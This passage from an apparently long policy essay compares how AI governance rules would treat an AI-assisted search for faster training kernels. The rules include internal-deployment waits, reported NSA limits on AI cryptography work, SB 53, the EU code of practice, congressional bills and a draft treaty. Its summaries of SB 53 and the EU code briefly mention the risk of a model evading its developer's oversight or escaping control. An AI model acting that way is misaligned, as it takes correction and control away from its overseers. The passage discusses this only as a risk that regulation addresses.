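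Anthropic has separately delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues in the meantime. The delay does not stop a kernel search and may even encourage one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned that laboratories could use the time freed by a limit on pretraining to find better ways to train. They could also shift effort to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well in pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

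A practical weakness of the wait is that someone must decide which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities. Anthropic makes that judgment about its own research, but it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly an employee's access and could in principle check its judgment.

A rule that ignored purpose would be easier to check. annawang (2026) proposes one in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each saved version of a new model. For a fixed number of days afterward, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor would not need to judge whether work on a kernel counts as capabilities research, because the rule would bar all work except safety testing during the wait. The rule would cover only models substantially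 more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and a minimum level of capability would exempt harmless ones. A system like AlphaTensor would presumably fall below that minimum.

But annawang's proposal would also leave older models unrestricted. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which only models trained at least nine months ago may assist AI research. This would bar every discovery system built on a recent language model from AI research, though engineers could still use a language model from last year to search for kernels.

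### Restricting a subject: cryptography

In late 2026 several laboratories apparently stopped giving their models certain mathematical problems in cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, had asked them to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI had each learned, from tests of models they had not yet released, that some cryptographic methods in wide use online have weaknesses. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

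*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, is more definite. Its unnamed sources say that all three companies paused work at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's on hold since October and Google's almost stopped since November. However, on 8 December Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed accounts of the request.

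The companies' own statement is narrower and does not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and would not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Because these safeguards cover internal models, they limit the companies' own staff as well as their customers.

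According to Reuters, the NSA is considering further rules. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might get a first look at important findings. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption programs.

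### What the cryptography case suggests about mathematics

If the reports are right, owners can stop working on a whole class of problems within weeks and without a new law. A restriction by subject can also cover any system the company runs, whether a general model or a specialized discovery system.

It is hard to define which research counts as cryptography. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, and a number theorist could study the same mathematics without mentioning encryption. On 30 November, while its cryptographic work was supposedly on hold, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the structures behind many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. This may be consistent with the pause, because the company could have finished the research earlier or the pause could have covered only other kinds of encryption. Outsiders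 cannot tell, since nobody has published the terms of the request.

A restriction on cryptography can also stop useful defensive work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing a dangerous discovery but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. No one can assume, either, that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument about testing is standard among cryptographers.

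Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes the security researcher Christopher Soghoian as saying that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Wheatley also reports that a clearance requirement could exclude foreign researchers from work they had written themselves, and that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the American ones.

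Secrecy helps with a cryptographic weakness because the damage comes from the wrong people learning about it. If only a few people at a laboratory know of a flaw and they tell only the government, the public is fairly safe. But a secret training kernel still has its full effect inside the laboratory that owns it, so neither the NSA's proposed first look nor restricting access to the result would limit the kernel's contribution to AI progress. To limit that contribution, the laboratory would have to refuse to give its system the problem or not install the resulting kernel.

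A pause on code-breaking also has a natural end. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, and once everyone has switched, a flaw in the old kind will matter much less (though anyone who has stored old messages could still use it to read them). No similar switch would make a faster kernel harmless, so someone who delays AI progress to allow time for safety research or new laws has to judge when the delay has been long enough.

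Companies also have different incentives for code-breaking than for improving the software that trains their models. Breaking encryption would bring a laboratory prestige but little money, and would alarm its customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide how such work is done. A company that accepts such control over code-breaking might not accept it over work on its training software.

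Goldwasser's argument about defense is much weaker for kernels, because finding a faster kernel early mostly makes training cheaper, while finding a flaw early lets defenders repair it. The argument that others will find the faster kernel anyway still applies, since a rival laboratory can run the same search.

The secrecy of the cryptography case would be a poor model for controls on AI progress. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use of dangerous models, but through a defined process that prevents arbitrary, secretive decisions. Without published rules, a laboratory cannot know which problems it may give its systems, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has complied.

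### Duties on internal use in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

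SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. In the terms used earlier, the definition mostly covers risk from conduct and dangerous misuse. Faster AI progress does not count as a harm, so a developer's quarterly reports could be honest without mentioning any work on kernels.

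The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes a little further. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under the Act the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Signatories with the most capable models assess risks such as loss of human control and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report describes how the company uses the model, including to develop other models.

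A regulator could learn from such a report that a company uses its model to write training kernels. But under the code, the company need only give a general description. It does not have to list the problems or get approval for each one, so the requirement is closer to a very brief submission log than to a limit.

Both regimes apply to general models, not to search programs. AlphaTensor would fall outside them because it was neither general nor very large. They would cover AlphaEvolve only through the Gemini model inside it.

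### Bills in Congress and a draft treaty

Several American proposals go beyond reporting, but none was law in early December 2026. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would not restrict internal kernel searches. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

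A limit on capability growth has an advantage over a list of forbidden problems, because nobody has to decide what a kernel will be used for. If the government set a maximum pace and could measure it, a more efficient kernel would let a laboratory reach the maximum at lower cost but not exceed it. However, capability growth is hard to measure. Public benchmarks can miss abilities that matter for AI research, and a laboratory could withhold its best model from the tests unless the evaluators knew it existed.

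In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine objects that it would criminalize AI that already exists. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

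The effect of a narrower ban would depend on its definition. A ban on AI that builds its successor without people would not cover AlphaEvolve, since Google's engineers choose the problem and put the solution into use. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would cover AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, but also a great deal of ordinary programming, because engineers at AI laboratories write much of their code with AI.

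The most explicit limit on research is in a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the number of computing operations used in training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Lifland names the treaty as one possible model for a deal with China, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

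A better kernel performs the same operations in less time, so it would not let anyone train a larger model under the treaty's cap on operations. The treaty's ban on research might stop the search for such a kernel, whether the search was done by a general model, AlphaEvolve or a person. The ban is the only proposal here that would clearly cover a specialized discovery system because of what it was asked to find. But inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden algorithm research from the rest of computer science, and matrix multiplication would be as hard for them to classify as for a company's reviewers.

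### The kernel request under each rule

The table shows what would happen to the engineer's request, made three days after the laboratory finished its new model, if each proposal were in effect as described and the laboratory complied.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Result for the kernel request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | Anthropic | Probably exempt; otherwise the old model does it now, or the new one in 11 days |
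| annawang's waiting period | Proposal | An auditor | The old model does it now, or the new one after the wait |
| Cryptography restrictions | Reported request; further rules under discussion | The companies and the NSA | Allowed, wrong subject |
| SB 53 | In force | State officials, from the company's summaries | Allowed, probably unreported |
| EU code of practice | In effect for companies that sign | The EU's AI Office | Allowed, perhaps covered by a general description |
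| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal regulator and embedded evaluators | Allowed within any limit on growth |
| Narrow ban on recursive self-improvement | Priority announced for the next Congress | Not settled | Depends on the definition |
| Draft treaty | Proposal | The treaty's inspectors | Probably forbidden |

None of the rules already in effect stops the search. Even if the 14-day wait covers kernels, it costs the laboratory very little. If the laboratory waited the remaining 11 days for the new model, it would lose about $300,000 of the $10 million annual saving. The engineer would do better to start with the old model. If the old model found a kernel that saved 0.9% instead of 1%, the laboratory could use that kernel for the 11 days, then repeat the search with the new model. It would lose only about $30,000, plus the cost of a second search. With a 90-day wait, it would lose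 about $240,000 using the same approach.

If the engineer had instead asked a cryptographic question, such as how to factor large numbers faster, the subject restriction might have blocked it immediately, even though the answer would probably not help AI training.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a cap on the computing that a company may use for AI research and development. This rule would not require anyone to judge the kernel request, but the request would still matter if the cap counted chip-hours, because a kernel that cut the time for each experiment by 1% would let the laboratory run about 1% more experiments. If the cap counted operations instead, the faster kernel would let the laboratory reach the cap sooner but not run more experiments.
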